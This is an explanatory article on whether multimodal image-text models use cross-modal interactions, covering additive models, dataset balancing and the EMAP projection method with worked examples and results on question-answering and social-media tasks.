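# Measuring whether multimodal models use interactions between image and text

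## What counts as an interaction between image and text

Multimodal machine learning builds models that take more than one kind of input, or modality. A common pairing is an image with text, such as a photograph and a question about it, or a meme and its caption. People build these models in the hope that the two inputs will inform each other, so that the words change how the model interprets the picture. But a model can also do well by evaluating the text and the image separately and adding the results. The two kinds of model may reach the same accuracy, so telling them apart requires an exact definition of interaction.

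*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a meme captioned "love the way you smell today". The caption is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk, although neither the caption nor the skunk picture is offensive alone. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" also removes the insult. A classifier that reads only the caption must give the skunk and roses memes the same label, so it misclassifies one of them. The dataset has 10,000 memes. For the hateful ones, annotators looked for a replacement image and a replacement text that would each make the meme harmless. Kiela and colleagues call these replacements benign confounders.

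### Additive and interactive models

A classifier gives every possible answer a raw score, the logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. Write f(t,v) for the score of one answer given a text t and an image v. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model additive if that score splits into two parts:

f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

Here f_T takes only the text and f_V takes only the image. Both functions can be arbitrarily complex. For example, f_T could be a large language model and f_V a large vision network, and the full model would still be additive if its output were the sum of theirs. A model that cannot be written as such a sum is interactive. Its cross-modal interaction is the part of its output that no sum of a text function and an image function can reproduce.

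The simplest additive model is a linear classifier on concatenated text and image features, because its weighted sum splits into a sum over the text features plus a sum over the image features. *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (2015) describes a system of roughly this form, which feeds the concatenated question and image features to a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). Its logits, the scores that enter the softmax, are therefore additive. Such a model can still correctly answer questions that seem to require an interaction. For example, the words "what colour" raise the score of every colour whatever the picture, and a banana in the picture raises the score of "yellow" whatever the question, so "yellow" can get the highest total score.

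Where does addition fail? Let the text be a single bit and the image a single bit. Every additive f then satisfies

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

since both sides equal f_T(0) + f_T(1) + f_V(0) + f_V(1). The function XOR is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree, which makes the left side 0 and the right side 2. So no additive function equals XOR. A cut-off does not rescue it either: both scores on the right would have to lie above the cut-off and both on the left below it, and then the two sums could not be equal.

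AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, also violates the equation (1 on the left, 0 on the right). An additive model can still compute AND with a cut-off, by answering "yes" when the score t + v is above 1.5. Hessel and Lee count 14 of the 16 possible functions of two bits as ones an additive model can represent, all but XOR and its negation. That count holds when the score only has to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. If the score must equal the function exactly, an additive model can represent only six: the two constants, each bit alone, and each bit negated.

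The skunk meme follows AND, since the insult needs both the line about smell and the skunk. An additive model can classify the meme and its benign confounders correctly by giving one point to the line, one point to the skunk, and setting the cut-off at 1.5. The confounders therefore ensure that a classifier with only one input makes errors, but they do not alone make an interaction necessary. Swapping the text between two hateful memes would make one necessary if both new pairs were harmless. For example, another meme in Kiela and colleagues puts "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed. Suppose that this line is harmless over the skunk and the line about smell is harmless over the tumbleweed. The two original pairs are hateful and the two swapped pairs are not, which is XOR with the labels flipped, so every additive model gets at least one of the four wrong.

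AND is thus partly additive, and one can work out how large the part is. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define an interaction as the variance that the separate effects of the variables cannot explain. Let X be +1 when the bits differ and −1 when they agree, a centred XOR. Then

AND(t,v) = 0.25 + 0.5(t − 0.5) + 0.5(v − 0.5) − 0.25X

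and OR has the same form with 0.75 in front and a plus sign before 0.25X. If both bits are fair and independent, the additive terms account for two thirds of the variance of AND and the XOR term for the remaining third.

Those shares hold only for that distribution of inputs, and Lengerich and colleagues argue that interaction effects are meaningful only relative to a distribution. In a collection where the text bit always equals the image bit, AND equals t on every pair that occurs, so an interaction term has nothing left to explain. Adding mismatched pairs, in which a text appears with an image from another example, makes AND differ from t again. The measured interaction also depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. Suppose a model starts from a logit of −3 and each of two clues adds 2. The logits are additive, but the probability rises from 5% with no clue to 27% with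 one and 73% with both, so the second clue appears to add about twice as much as the first.

### Dependence, non-additivity and need

People who say that a model "uses both modalities" may be answering any of three questions:

- Does the model depend on a modality, so that its output moves when someone changes the image and keeps the text?
- Does its output contain a non-additive part?
- Does the correct label require a non-additive part?

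An additive model can depend heavily on both image and text, but it has no interaction between them. A model that multiplies text features by image features has a non-additive part, but that part may be too small to change any answer, or the task may not require it. A linear classifier trained on XOR cannot represent the interaction that the labels require.

A task can need both the image and the text without needing an interaction between them, though the two requirements are easily confused. For example, a dataset could pair pictures of apples with the question "Are there more than n apples?", where n is always either the true count m or m − 1. Knowing only n or only m gives almost no information about the answer. But the answer is "yes" exactly when m − n is positive, and m − n is the sum of a function of the image (m) and a function of the text (−n). An additive model can therefore score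 100%, and shuffling the questions among the pictures lowers its accuracy to about chance.

Shuffling experiments test whether a model depends on each input, which it can do without using interactions between them. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) replaced the image or the question with one from another example across 23 visual question-answering benchmarks. They found shortcuts through a single modality on all but four. On those four, the models needed both inputs, but some could in principle have combined the two by adding their separate contributions.

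Interactions can be studied in the data or in a trained model. Whether a task needs an interaction depends on how its texts, images and labels go together, which doesn't depend on training a model. A non-additive part is a property of a trained function, and one can look for it without labels. Liang (2024), in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, treats the interactions that a task requires (for instance in sarcasm, where the words clash with the tone of voice) separately from whether a model has learned them. Hessel and Lee make a similar distinction about additive projection, their method of replacing a trained model with its closest additive version. They say it gives insight into a fixed model on a fixed dataset but shows nothing fundamental about the reasoning that a task demands. Madaan and colleagues try to draw conclusions about the data from a majority vote of three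 models, but all three belong to the Cambrian-1 family, so the vote would not correct any weakness they share.

Measures of interaction in the data usually quantify information. The entropy of a label, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the uncertainty about it in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The mutual information I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that knowing the text removes on average. The conditional mutual information I(V;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,V) is the average uncertainty that the image removes once the text is known. If T and V are independent fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ, then H(Y) is 1 bit, I(T;Y) and I(V;Y) are both 0, and I(V;Y|T) is 1, because the second coin determines Y once the first is known. Information theorists call that bit synergy, meaning information available only from both sources together.

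### Why comparing accuracies falls short

Researchers usually compare scores to show that a model combines image and text, and visual question answering (VQA) gave them an early reason to distrust this evidence. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a small neural network to judge whether an image, a question and a candidate answer belong together. They tested it on Visual7W, where each question has four candidate answers. With all its inputs, the network reached 67.1% accuracy, a record at the time. Without the image, it still reached 58.5%, more than the 55.6% of an earlier attention-based model that had the image. Given only the candidate answers, it reached 52.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

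Hessel and Lee describe this as a challenge "broken" by a method that ignored the image entirely, which slightly overstates the result. The version without the image was competitive, but it was less accurate than the best earlier system (62.2%) and the full version of the same method. Adding the image raised accuracy from 63% to roughly 77% on questions about what someone is doing, but only from 55% to 56% on counting questions.

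The problem remains ten years later, even with much larger models. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five current models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 51.2% on the college-level exam questions in MMMU and 66.7% on the science diagram questions in AI2D. Yuan and colleagues discarded 40.7% of all items because the models answered them too reliably from text alone. They attribute this to questions whose wording gives the answer away and to facts the models already know.

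Such results led researchers to report unimodal baselines, which are models that receive only one modality, and to point out that the fused model beats them. Beating these baselines shows that both inputs help, but it does not show how the model combines them. A fused model that only adds the contributions of image and text will also beat them whenever each input carries information the other lacks. The apple model, for example, beats both baselines by a wide margin.

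The other common argument compares an interactive model with an additive one and attributes the difference to interaction, but the two models usually differ in other ways too. Jabri and colleagues also trained a linear version of their network, which got 44.7%. In the linear version, the image and the question add the same amount to the score of all four candidates, so it in effect chooses by the answer text alone. The neural network restricted to answer text got 52.9%, so a more flexible model of one modality gained 8 points without using the image.

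The baselines of Kiela and colleagues show how hard it can be to untangle such gains. On a test set where guessing gives 50% and people reach 84.7%:

| Model | Image features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | none | 62.8% |
| Average of text-only and image-only scores | grid | 63.2% |
| Bitransformer (mixes words and image features in one network) | grid | 62.8% |
| Bitransformer | regions | 67.7% |
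| Visual BERT, pretrained on image-caption pairs | regions | 69.5% |

The average is an additive model, and the bitransformer with the same grid features does no better. The bitransformer outperforms the average only when it uses features from an object detector, which describe regions of the picture. A classifier with region features alone is no more accurate than one with grid features alone (52.4% against 52.7%), so the region features seem to help only when combined with text, which hints at an interaction. An additive model with region features would help show whether the improvement comes from an interaction or only from better image features, but the baselines don't include one. Scores also varied by one or two points between training runs.

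Sometimes accuracy improves without a change in architecture. In *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, Kazemi and Elqursh (2017) set a new record on VQA with a simple model and noted that others had reported much lower accuracy with very similar ones. Hessel and Lee list commonly suspected causes of small gaps of this kind: the search over training settings, the random seed, and the number of models tried before reporting the best.

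### Balanced and unbalanced datasets

Another response is to change the data so that guessing from one modality no longer works well. In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" scored 87%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQA 2.0 to counter this. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They point out that the entropy of the answer given the question has to rise, because even if all answers were equally common overall, a model could still guess from the question's wording.

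It rose by 56% on average across question types, though workers could find no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. A question-only model's accuracy fell from 48.2% on the old data to 43.0% on the new. That is still far above the 24.0% from always giving the most common answer, so balancing weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

Hudson and Manning (2019) argue in *GQA* that open questions (those without a yes-or-no answer) remain largely unbalanced in VQA 2.0. They generated their own questions from detailed annotations of objects and relations in photographs, sorted them into groups, such as questions about the colour of apples, and removed some of the questions with the most common answers in each group. On the resulting dataset, a model given only the question scored 41.1%, a model given only the image scored 17.8%, a simple model given both scored 46.6%, and people scored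 89.3%.

Balancing can force an interaction when it pairs the same pictures with different questions. If the answer to "Is the cat on the left?" is yes for the first picture and no for the second, and the answer to "Is the dog on the left?" is no for the first and yes for the second, the four labels form an XOR pattern. A single question with two pictures does not force an interaction, because a function of the image alone can separate them.

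Unbalanced datasets are not designed this way. Researchers collect existing material, such as Instagram posts labelled by the author's intent or Reddit posts ranked by popularity. There is reason to expect interactions in such posts. The critic Roland Barthes held that text and image multiply each other's meaning, and many who study captions and advertisements agree. But Hessel and Lee warn that rebalancing such data afterwards may hide the patterns researchers collected it to study. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the dataset to show that a model uses interactions, and have to test the trained model itself.

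## Finding the closest additive version of a trained model

Hessel and Lee proposed such a test, called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). It takes a trained classifier and computes the scores that the closest additive model would give on the same test set. If the additive scores produce fewer correct answers than the original ones, the classifier got some answers right through interaction. If accuracy stays the same, interaction brought no net gain in accuracy on that test set.

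EMAP needs only one trained model. Both sets of scores come from the same weights, which avoids the usual problems of comparing separate models, and the method has no settings to tune. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues instead looked for interactions by comparing the performance of restricted and unrestricted models in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*.

### The algorithm

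Take a test set of N pairs of a text and an image. For a single possible answer, EMAP works as follows:

1. Run the model on every text with every image, N² pairings in all. Put the score f(t_i, v_j) in row i and column j of a table. The N real pairs lie on the diagonal and the rest are mismatched pairs.
2. Average each row. This gives the typical score of each text over all the images.
3. Average each column. This gives the typical score of each image over all the texts.
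4. Average the whole table to get the grand mean, μ.
5. For each real pair, add its row average to its column average and subtract μ.

As a formula, the projected score of pair i is

f̂(t_i, v_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(t_i, v_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(t_j, v_i) − μ

We subtract μ because the row and column averages both include the general level of the scores. If a model gave every pairing a score of 5, the two averages would add up to 10, and subtracting μ = 5 would give the correct value. Equation 3 in the paper mistakenly prints a plus sign before μ, but the paper's algorithm and worked example both subtract it.

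When there are several possible answers, each has its own table, and the steps run separately on each table. The projected model then picks the answer with the highest projected score.

The formula leaves an additive model's scores unchanged, as it should. If f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v), the row average is f_T(t_i) plus the mean of f_V, the column average is f_V(v_i) plus the mean of f_T, and μ is the sum of the two means. Adding the row and column averages and subtracting μ gives f_T(t_i) + f_V(v_i), the original score.

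### A worked example

Hessel and Lee illustrate the method with three pairs and a yes-or-no task, where a logit above zero means "yes":

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The projected scores of the three real pairs are:

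- pair 1: −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8 (originally −1.3)
- pair 2: 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.1 (originally 3.0)
- pair 3: 0.57 + 0.53 − 0.60 = 0.5 (originally 0.7)

With the misprinted plus sign they would be 0.4, 3.3 and 1.7, and the first answer would change from "no" to "yes".

The same sum gives a projected score for the six mismatched pairs too. Subtracting all nine projected scores from the originals leaves the residuals, which are the interaction part of the scores:

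| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Text 2 | −0.43 | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| Text 3 | 0.93 | −1.13 | 0.20 |

Text 2 and image 2, for instance, score 0.90 higher together than their separate averages predict. Every row and column of residuals sums to zero.

The residuals are closely related to the equation that ruled out XOR. For a text t and an image v, pick another text t′ and another image v′ and compute

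f(t,v) + f(t′,v′) − f(t′,v) − f(t,v′)

This quantity is zero for any additive model. The residual of t and v is the average of this quantity over all texts t′ and images v′ in the test set.

### Why no additive function comes closer

"Closest" here means least squares. Let a_i be the contribution of text i and b_j the contribution of image j. EMAP minimises

Σ_i Σ_j (f(t_i, v_j) − a_i − b_j)²

over all possible values of the 2N contributions. Hessel and Lee prove this by showing that the sum is convex, so that any point where all its derivatives are zero is a global minimum. The derivative with respect to a_i is zero when the residuals in row i sum to zero, and the derivative with respect to b_j is zero when those in column j do. The EMAP residuals meet both conditions.

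One can also see it without calculus. Write r_ij for the EMAP residuals and suppose that someone tries to improve the projection by adding p_i to every score in row i and q_j to every score in column j. The total squared error becomes

Σ r_ij² − 2 Σ r_ij (p_i + q_j) + Σ (p_i + q_j)²

The middle term is zero because each p_i multiplies the sum of a row of residuals, each q_j multiplies the sum of a column, and all these sums are zero. The change therefore increases the error by Σ (p_i + q_j)², which is zero only if p_i + q_j is zero in every cell. So the projected scores are the unique optimum.

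The separate contributions are not unique, because adding 5 to every text's contribution and subtracting 5 from every image's leaves all the sums unchanged. We can therefore say how much more one text contributes than another, but not how much a text contributes in absolute terms. Lengerich and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem, in which effects can also move between the separate terms and the interaction term without changing any prediction. Two descriptions of the same model may then show different amounts of interaction, unless some rule fixes the split.

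### Functional analysis of variance

The rule that EMAP follows comes from statistics. Hessel and Lee build on a method that Giles Hooker published in 2004 for projecting any function onto functions with a chosen structure. They extended it to multimodal models with several outputs and proved that the version computed from a finite test set is optimal. Hooker's method uses functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), which splits a function of two inputs into four parts:

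f(t,v) = μ + g_T(t) + g_V(v) + g_TV(t,v)

Here g_T is a text's average score minus μ, g_V is the same for an image, and g_TV is the remainder. EMAP keeps μ, g_T, and g_V and drops g_TV. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* lists the properties that make this split useful. The parts other than μ average to zero, they are uncorrelated with one another, and their variances add up to the variance of the whole function.

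In the worked example, the squared distances of the nine scores from 0.60 add up to 11.14. The text part accounts for 6.21 of this (56%), the image part for 1.15 (10%) and the residuals for 3.79 (34%).

The split between additive effects and interaction can differ from what a model's formula suggests. *Functional Decomposition* considers the function x₁x₂ with both inputs positive. Raising x₁ always raises the output, so x₁ has an effect of its own, even though the formula looks like pure interaction. If each input is 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally common, the products are 1, 3, 3 and 9, and the two separate effects account for 89% of their variance. If each input is −1 or 1 instead, the separate effects account for none of it. So a layer that multiplies text features by image features may still produce a mostly additive model, depending on where the features are centred.

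Lengerich and colleagues compute the same split with a different algorithm. It starts with a table of interaction effects and moves the average of each row and column into the separate effects, until every row and column averages zero. The table in the worked example needs only one pass. Subtracting the row averages, then the column averages of what is left, gives the residuals above. When some pairings carry more weight than others, subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm may need more passes.

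### A check on data where interaction is necessary

To test whether EMAP removes interactions between image and text, Hessel and Lee built an artificial task that no additive model can learn. They drew pairs of random 100-dimensional vectors of length one and kept only pairs whose dot product was above 0.25 or below −0.25. The label was 1 if the dot product was positive and 0 if it was negative. They multiplied one vector by a random matrix to make a 2,000-dimensional "image" and the other by a different random matrix to make a 1,000-dimensional "text".

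A dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so the label depends on how the vectors relate and can't be predicted from either one alone. For any given text, the images are as likely to point away from it as towards it, so the scores of a perfect classifier would average out to about zero along every row. The same would be true of every column, so the scores EMAP computes from these averages would also be close to zero.

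Hessel and Lee trained three classifiers on this data. One was a support vector machine (SVM) with a polynomial kernel, which lets it multiply features together.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Polynomial-kernel SVM | 99.6% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 99.0% | 53.8% |

The two interactive models solved the task but fell to about chance after projection. The linear model never got far above chance, and EMAP left it unchanged because it was already additive. With 500 test examples, the accuracy of guessing varies by roughly 2 points either way, so the remaining differences from 50% mean little.

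This is the easiest possible case because the task has no additive part. Hessel and Lee also looked at logical functions in general, some of which an additive model can represent. They gave the text and the image three binary features each, sampled more than five million random logical circuits, and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly. In a further test with 10,000 random circuits of each size, the additive approximations got worse as the number of variables grew, while a model free to combine the two inputs fitted every circuit. Random circuits may not resemble real tasks, and Hessel and Lee call this a toy case. But the results show that EMAP can't imitate every interactive model, so a close match between a projection and the original model reflects something about that model.

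### Logits or probabilities

Hessel and Lee apply EMAP to logits, and applying it to probabilities can give a different result. The earlier model with two clues is additive in its logits, so EMAP leaves those unchanged. Applying EMAP to the model's probabilities instead, with the four cases equally common, lowers the value for both clues from 73% to 67% and the value for no clue from 5% to −1%, which cannot be a probability.

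*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) measures interactions between tissue images and gene activity in a model that predicts brain tumour survival. It uses the logarithm of the predicted risk because converting that to the risk itself would turn sums into products, creating interactions that the network had not learned.

Projecting log-probabilities instead of logits doesn't change which answer scores highest. For a given text and image, the two differ by an amount that is the same for every answer, and the projection of that amount is also the same for every answer.

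### Why the averages include mismatched pairs

EMAP averages a text's scores over all the images in the test set, including many that would never appear with that text. This uses the marginal distribution of images. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) explains that using the conditional distribution, which means averaging only over images that go with the text, goes wrong because the average would also pick up associations between the inputs themselves.

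Suppose a model ignores the text and scores 1 when the picture shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose captions mention a dog exactly when the picture shows one. If we average each caption's scores over matching images only, captions that mention a dog get 1 and the others get 0, so the caption seems to affect the score. If we average over all images, every caption gets the same score, as it should for a model that ignores captions.

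There is also a more basic reason to score mismatched pairs. In most test sets each text appears with just one image, so an additive model can reproduce any model's scores on those N pairs exactly, by setting f_T(t_i) to the score for pair i and f_V to zero. An interaction can therefore be detected only by including the mismatched pairs.

However, some of these pairings may be unlike anything in the training data, a problem EMAP shares with other measures. *Functional Decomposition* describes a generalised functional ANOVA, also by Hooker, which can give less weight to implausible combinations. Its components are hard to compute because one has to solve for all of them together, and they can mix up the effects of correlated inputs. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues likewise say that the decomposition has an explicit form for independent inputs but is still challenging to obtain for dependent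 ones.

### Cost and sample size

EMAP scores every text with every image, so the number of scores grows with the square of the test set's size. With 10,000 image-text pairs, it needs 100 million scores. A model that encodes text and images separately before joining them has to encode each text and each image only once, but its joint layers still have to run on every combination.

When running EMAP on the full dataset takes too much computation, Hessel and Lee recommend running it several times on random samples of, say, 500 pairs. Fifteen samples of 500 pairs require 3.75 million scores.

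Samples much smaller than that would be a problem, because each real pair counts toward both its row average and its column average. The pair's original score has a weight of 2/N − 1/N² in its projected score. At N = 500 that is 0.4%, which is negligible in most cases. At N = 3, as in the worked example, it is 5/9, so more than half of each original score, including any interaction, carries over. With a single pair, EMAP returns the original score.

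### What a change in accuracy means

EMAP measures how much a model's interactions improve its answers, not whether the model has any. In the worked example, interactions account for 34% of the variance in the scores, but the scores of all three real pairs keep their signs after projection, so accuracy stays the same whatever the correct labels are. Only the score for a mismatched pair, text 3 with image 2, changes sign.

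Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. It can even rise, since projection may remove interactions that the model learned from noise. Hessel and Lee therefore also count how often a model and its projection choose the same answer. The residuals' share of the variance measures how much interaction there is, useful or not, and calculating it requires no labels. Similarly, Friedman suggested in 2001 checking how well the averages for two groups of inputs together predict the model's output. More recent work such as *MSCR* (2026) also reports the share of a model's output that comes from interactions, but calculates it from Shapley values.

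A drop in accuracy shows that this model's correct answers relied on interaction, but another model might get them right without it. Suppose a classifier gives the hateful skunk meme a score of 1 and the three harmless combinations −6 each, so that all four answers are correct. The scores average −2.5 for the line about smell, −2.5 for the skunk and −4.25 overall, so the projected score of the hateful meme is −2.5 − 2.5 + 4.25 = −0.75. EMAP now labels it harmless, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. But an additive model can classify all four correctly, as the scoring with one point for each clue and a cut-off of 1.5 showed. EMAP finds the additive function closest to the model's scores, which may not be the one that gets the most answers right.

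For this reason, Hessel and Lee advise researchers to train the strongest additive model they can and report it alongside the EMAP of their best interactive model. The additive model shows how well the task can be solved without interactions between image and text, and EMAP shows whether the interactive model benefits from them.

*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* makes a related criticism.

 

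According to this 2023 paper, EMAP and similar measures examine only the jointly trained model, in which the modalities have already competed during training. If the text was so easy to learn from that the network made little use of the images, EMAP will show that the images contribute little. That is true of the trained network, but it doesn't show how much the images could have contributed. Separate text-only and image-only models help to estimate that.

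Hessel and Lee note that one can list the pairs for which projection changes the answer, but caution against drawing conclusions from individual cases. *DIME* (2022) adapts the idea to single examples. It splits a model into unimodal contributions and interactions, then applies LIME, a standard method for explaining individual predictions, to each part.

*MultiViz* (2022) treats EMAP as a measure over a whole dataset and adds a test for interactions between particular features, such as a word and a region of the image. The test checks whether the second derivative of the score with respect to both features is nonzero. This avoids EMAP's N² pairings, but it can miss interactions in piecewise linear networks. For example, the function that returns x + y when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise is not additive, yet its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't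 exist. EMAP compares scores across whole inputs instead of using derivatives, so it would detect that interaction whenever the test set includes pairings on both sides of the bend.

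## What removing interactions does to accuracy on real tasks

In 2020 Hessel and Lee ran EMAP on nine real tasks. Two used the balanced question-answering datasets VQA 2.0 and GQA, and the other seven used unbalanced datasets of posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. Removing interactions lowered accuracy by 19 to 30 points on question answering but made almost no difference on six of the seven social media tasks.

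### Balanced question answering

For question answering they used LXMERT, a 2019 model that then held the best results on both datasets. LXMERT first processes the words and 36 regions of the picture separately, then passes both through five joint layers where interactions can form. It chooses its answer from a fixed list, with about 3,100 entries for VQA 2.0 and 1,800 for GQA. Hessel and Lee drew 15 random samples of 500 questions from each dataset, applied EMAP to each sample and averaged the results:

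| Dataset | LXMERT | LXMERT after EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LXMERT relies heavily on interactions here, as one would expect when the same picture comes with several questions that have different answers.

The projection still beats always giving the most common answer by 17 points on VQA 2.0 and 23 on GQA. Much of that gain probably comes from the wording of the questions. Hessel and Lee point out that models given only the question reach 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets, about as accurate as the projection. The comparison is rough, since the models and the test questions differ, but it suggests that the picture helps LXMERT mostly by interacting with the question.

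### Seven tasks from social media

The other seven tasks came from five earlier papers:

- I-INT, I-SEM and I-CTX use the same 1,300 Instagram posts. The model predicts the author's intent (seven classes), whether the meanings of image and caption run parallel, amplify each other or diverge, and how far the two overlap literally (three classes).
- T-VIS has 3,900 tweets in four classes, which combine two yes-or-no questions: does the image show what the words mention, and does it add to the meaning?
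- R-POP has 87,200 posts from a picture forum on Reddit. The model predicts which of two posts became more popular.
- T-ST1 and T-ST2 have 600 and 4,000 tweets, which the model classifies as positive or negative.

Some of the researchers who created these datasets expected interactions to matter. Kruk and colleagues, who labelled the Instagram posts, wrote that combining text and image "requires inference that creates a new meaning". Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro, who created T-VIS, attributed part of their neural model's advantage over an additive baseline to interaction.

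Hessel and Lee trained an additive model and four interactive ones for these tasks. The additive model was a linear classifier on text features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and image features from a pretrained vision network. The interactive models were an SVM with a polynomial kernel, a neural network whose inputs included the products of text and image features, LXMERT, and a version of LXMERT that also received the linear model's scores. With those scores already in place, LXMERT only had to learn what the linear model had missed. They then projected the best interactive model for each task:

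| Task | Measure | Text only | Image only | Linear, both inputs | Best interactive | Its projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-INT | AUC | 89.9 | 73.6 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| I-SEM | AUC | 71.8 | 56.5 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| I-CTX | AUC | 81.2 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| T-VIS | Weighted F1 | 37.6 | 47.2 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| R-POP | Accuracy | 61.1 | 59.1 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
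| T-ST1 | AUC | 69.0 | 73.3 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| T-ST2 | Accuracy | 73.1 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a random example of a class a higher score than a random example outside it, so guessing gives 50. F1 combines the share of the model's picks for a class that are right with the share of that class's examples that it finds. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighting each class by its number of examples.

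On every task except T-VIS, the projection scores at most 0.2 points below the original model. Some of these tasks are weak tests of interaction, though. On I-CTX, a text-only model comes within 0.3 points of the best score, so the image adds little, with or without interactions.

These scores date from 2020, when progress came largely from better text features. A linear model using only text beat the best earlier multimodal system on all three Instagram tasks and on T-ST2. Hessel and Lee credit RoBERTa for most of their improvement over earlier work.

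### A gain without interaction

On T-ST2, the SVM got 80.9% of the tweets right, and its projection, which contains no interaction between text and image, got 80.7%. Comparing models in the usual way would suggest that interaction helps, because the linear model got only 76.1% and the other three interactive models also beat it, by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

Out of 4,041 tweets, the SVM got about 194 more right than the linear model. Projecting the SVM to remove all interaction changed its answer for about 133 tweets. The SVM had been right on 53% of those and the projection was right on the rest, so the projection got eight fewer tweets right than the SVM.

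How can one additive model beat another by almost five points? The linear model is additive in a very restricted way, because it can only add up weighted features. An SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 can also multiply them. If t and v are the lists of text and image features, its score has the form

f(t,v) = a·t + b·v + tᵀAt + vᵀBv + tᵀCv + constant

The linear model has only a·t, b·v and the constant. The matrix A holds weights for products of two text features, B does the same for two image features, and C for a text feature times an image feature. Only the C term can create an interaction between modalities. Working out the row and column averages shows that EMAP removes exactly

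(t − t̄)ᵀC(v − v̄)

where t̄ and v̄ are the average features of the texts and images in the test set. The products within the text and within the image survive. (Hessel and Lee also allowed degree 3, where the formula is longer but products within one modality survive in the same way.)

The better score may therefore come from a more flexible reading of the text, of the image, or of both. EMAP shows that an additive model can get 80.7% on these tweets, but not which of these improved the score. Interactions may still have helped during training, since the projection comes from a model that had them.

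One step in preparing T-ST2 may have made interactions less useful. Each tweet in the source data has two sentiment labels, and Hessel and Lee followed earlier work in dropping tweets with one positive and one negative label. The two labels appear to describe the text and the image. If so, this step removed tweets whose text and image express opposite sentiments, where one would most expect the image to change the meaning of the text.

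### Where interaction did help

On T-VIS, the best model was LXMERT combined with the linear model's scores. It scored 53.4, but projection lowered this to 51.0, slightly below the linear model's 51.3. The SVM and the smaller neural network did not beat the linear model even before projection.

An interactive model beats a linear one on both T-VIS and T-ST2, and by more on T-ST2, so the two tasks would look alike in an ordinary results table. Only the projection shows the difference between them, and for T-VIS it supports Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro's claim that interaction contributes.

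The answers that changed suggest that LXMERT used interactions mainly to judge whether the image shows what the text mentions. Most of the changes that mattered were between two classes that differ only in this respect, and in both the image adds no meaning. When LXMERT predicted that the image showed what the text mentioned and the projection predicted that it didn't, LXMERT was right 255 times and the projection 165 times. When the predictions were reversed, LXMERT was right 77 times and the projection 48 times. This judgment depends on comparing the image with the text, which an additive model can't do directly.

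Hessel and Lee examined some tweets that LXMERT got right only when it could use interactions between image and text. One shows a dog with eyebrows, away from the centre of the picture, and the eyebrows may be hard to recognise without the caption. Another pairs a caption about music with a screenshot of music software. Someone reading only the caption might imagine a person playing a horn.

### How many answers change

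Accuracy alone would not reveal gains and losses that cancelled out, so Hessel and Lee also counted how often each model and its projection gave the same answer. For comparison, they retrained each model with a different random seed and counted how often the two versions agreed:

| Task | Best model | Agreement with its projection | Agreement with a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-INT | SVM | 95.6% | 99.9% |
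| I-SEM | SVM | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| I-CTX | SVM | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| T-ST2 | SVM | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| R-POP | LXMERT | 96.3% | 87.6% |
| T-ST1 | LXMERT | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| T-VIS | LXMERT | 85.5% | 75.5% |

Projection changes less than 5% of the answers on every task but T-VIS. That leaves little room for large gains and losses to cancel out, so these models are close to additive on their test sets.

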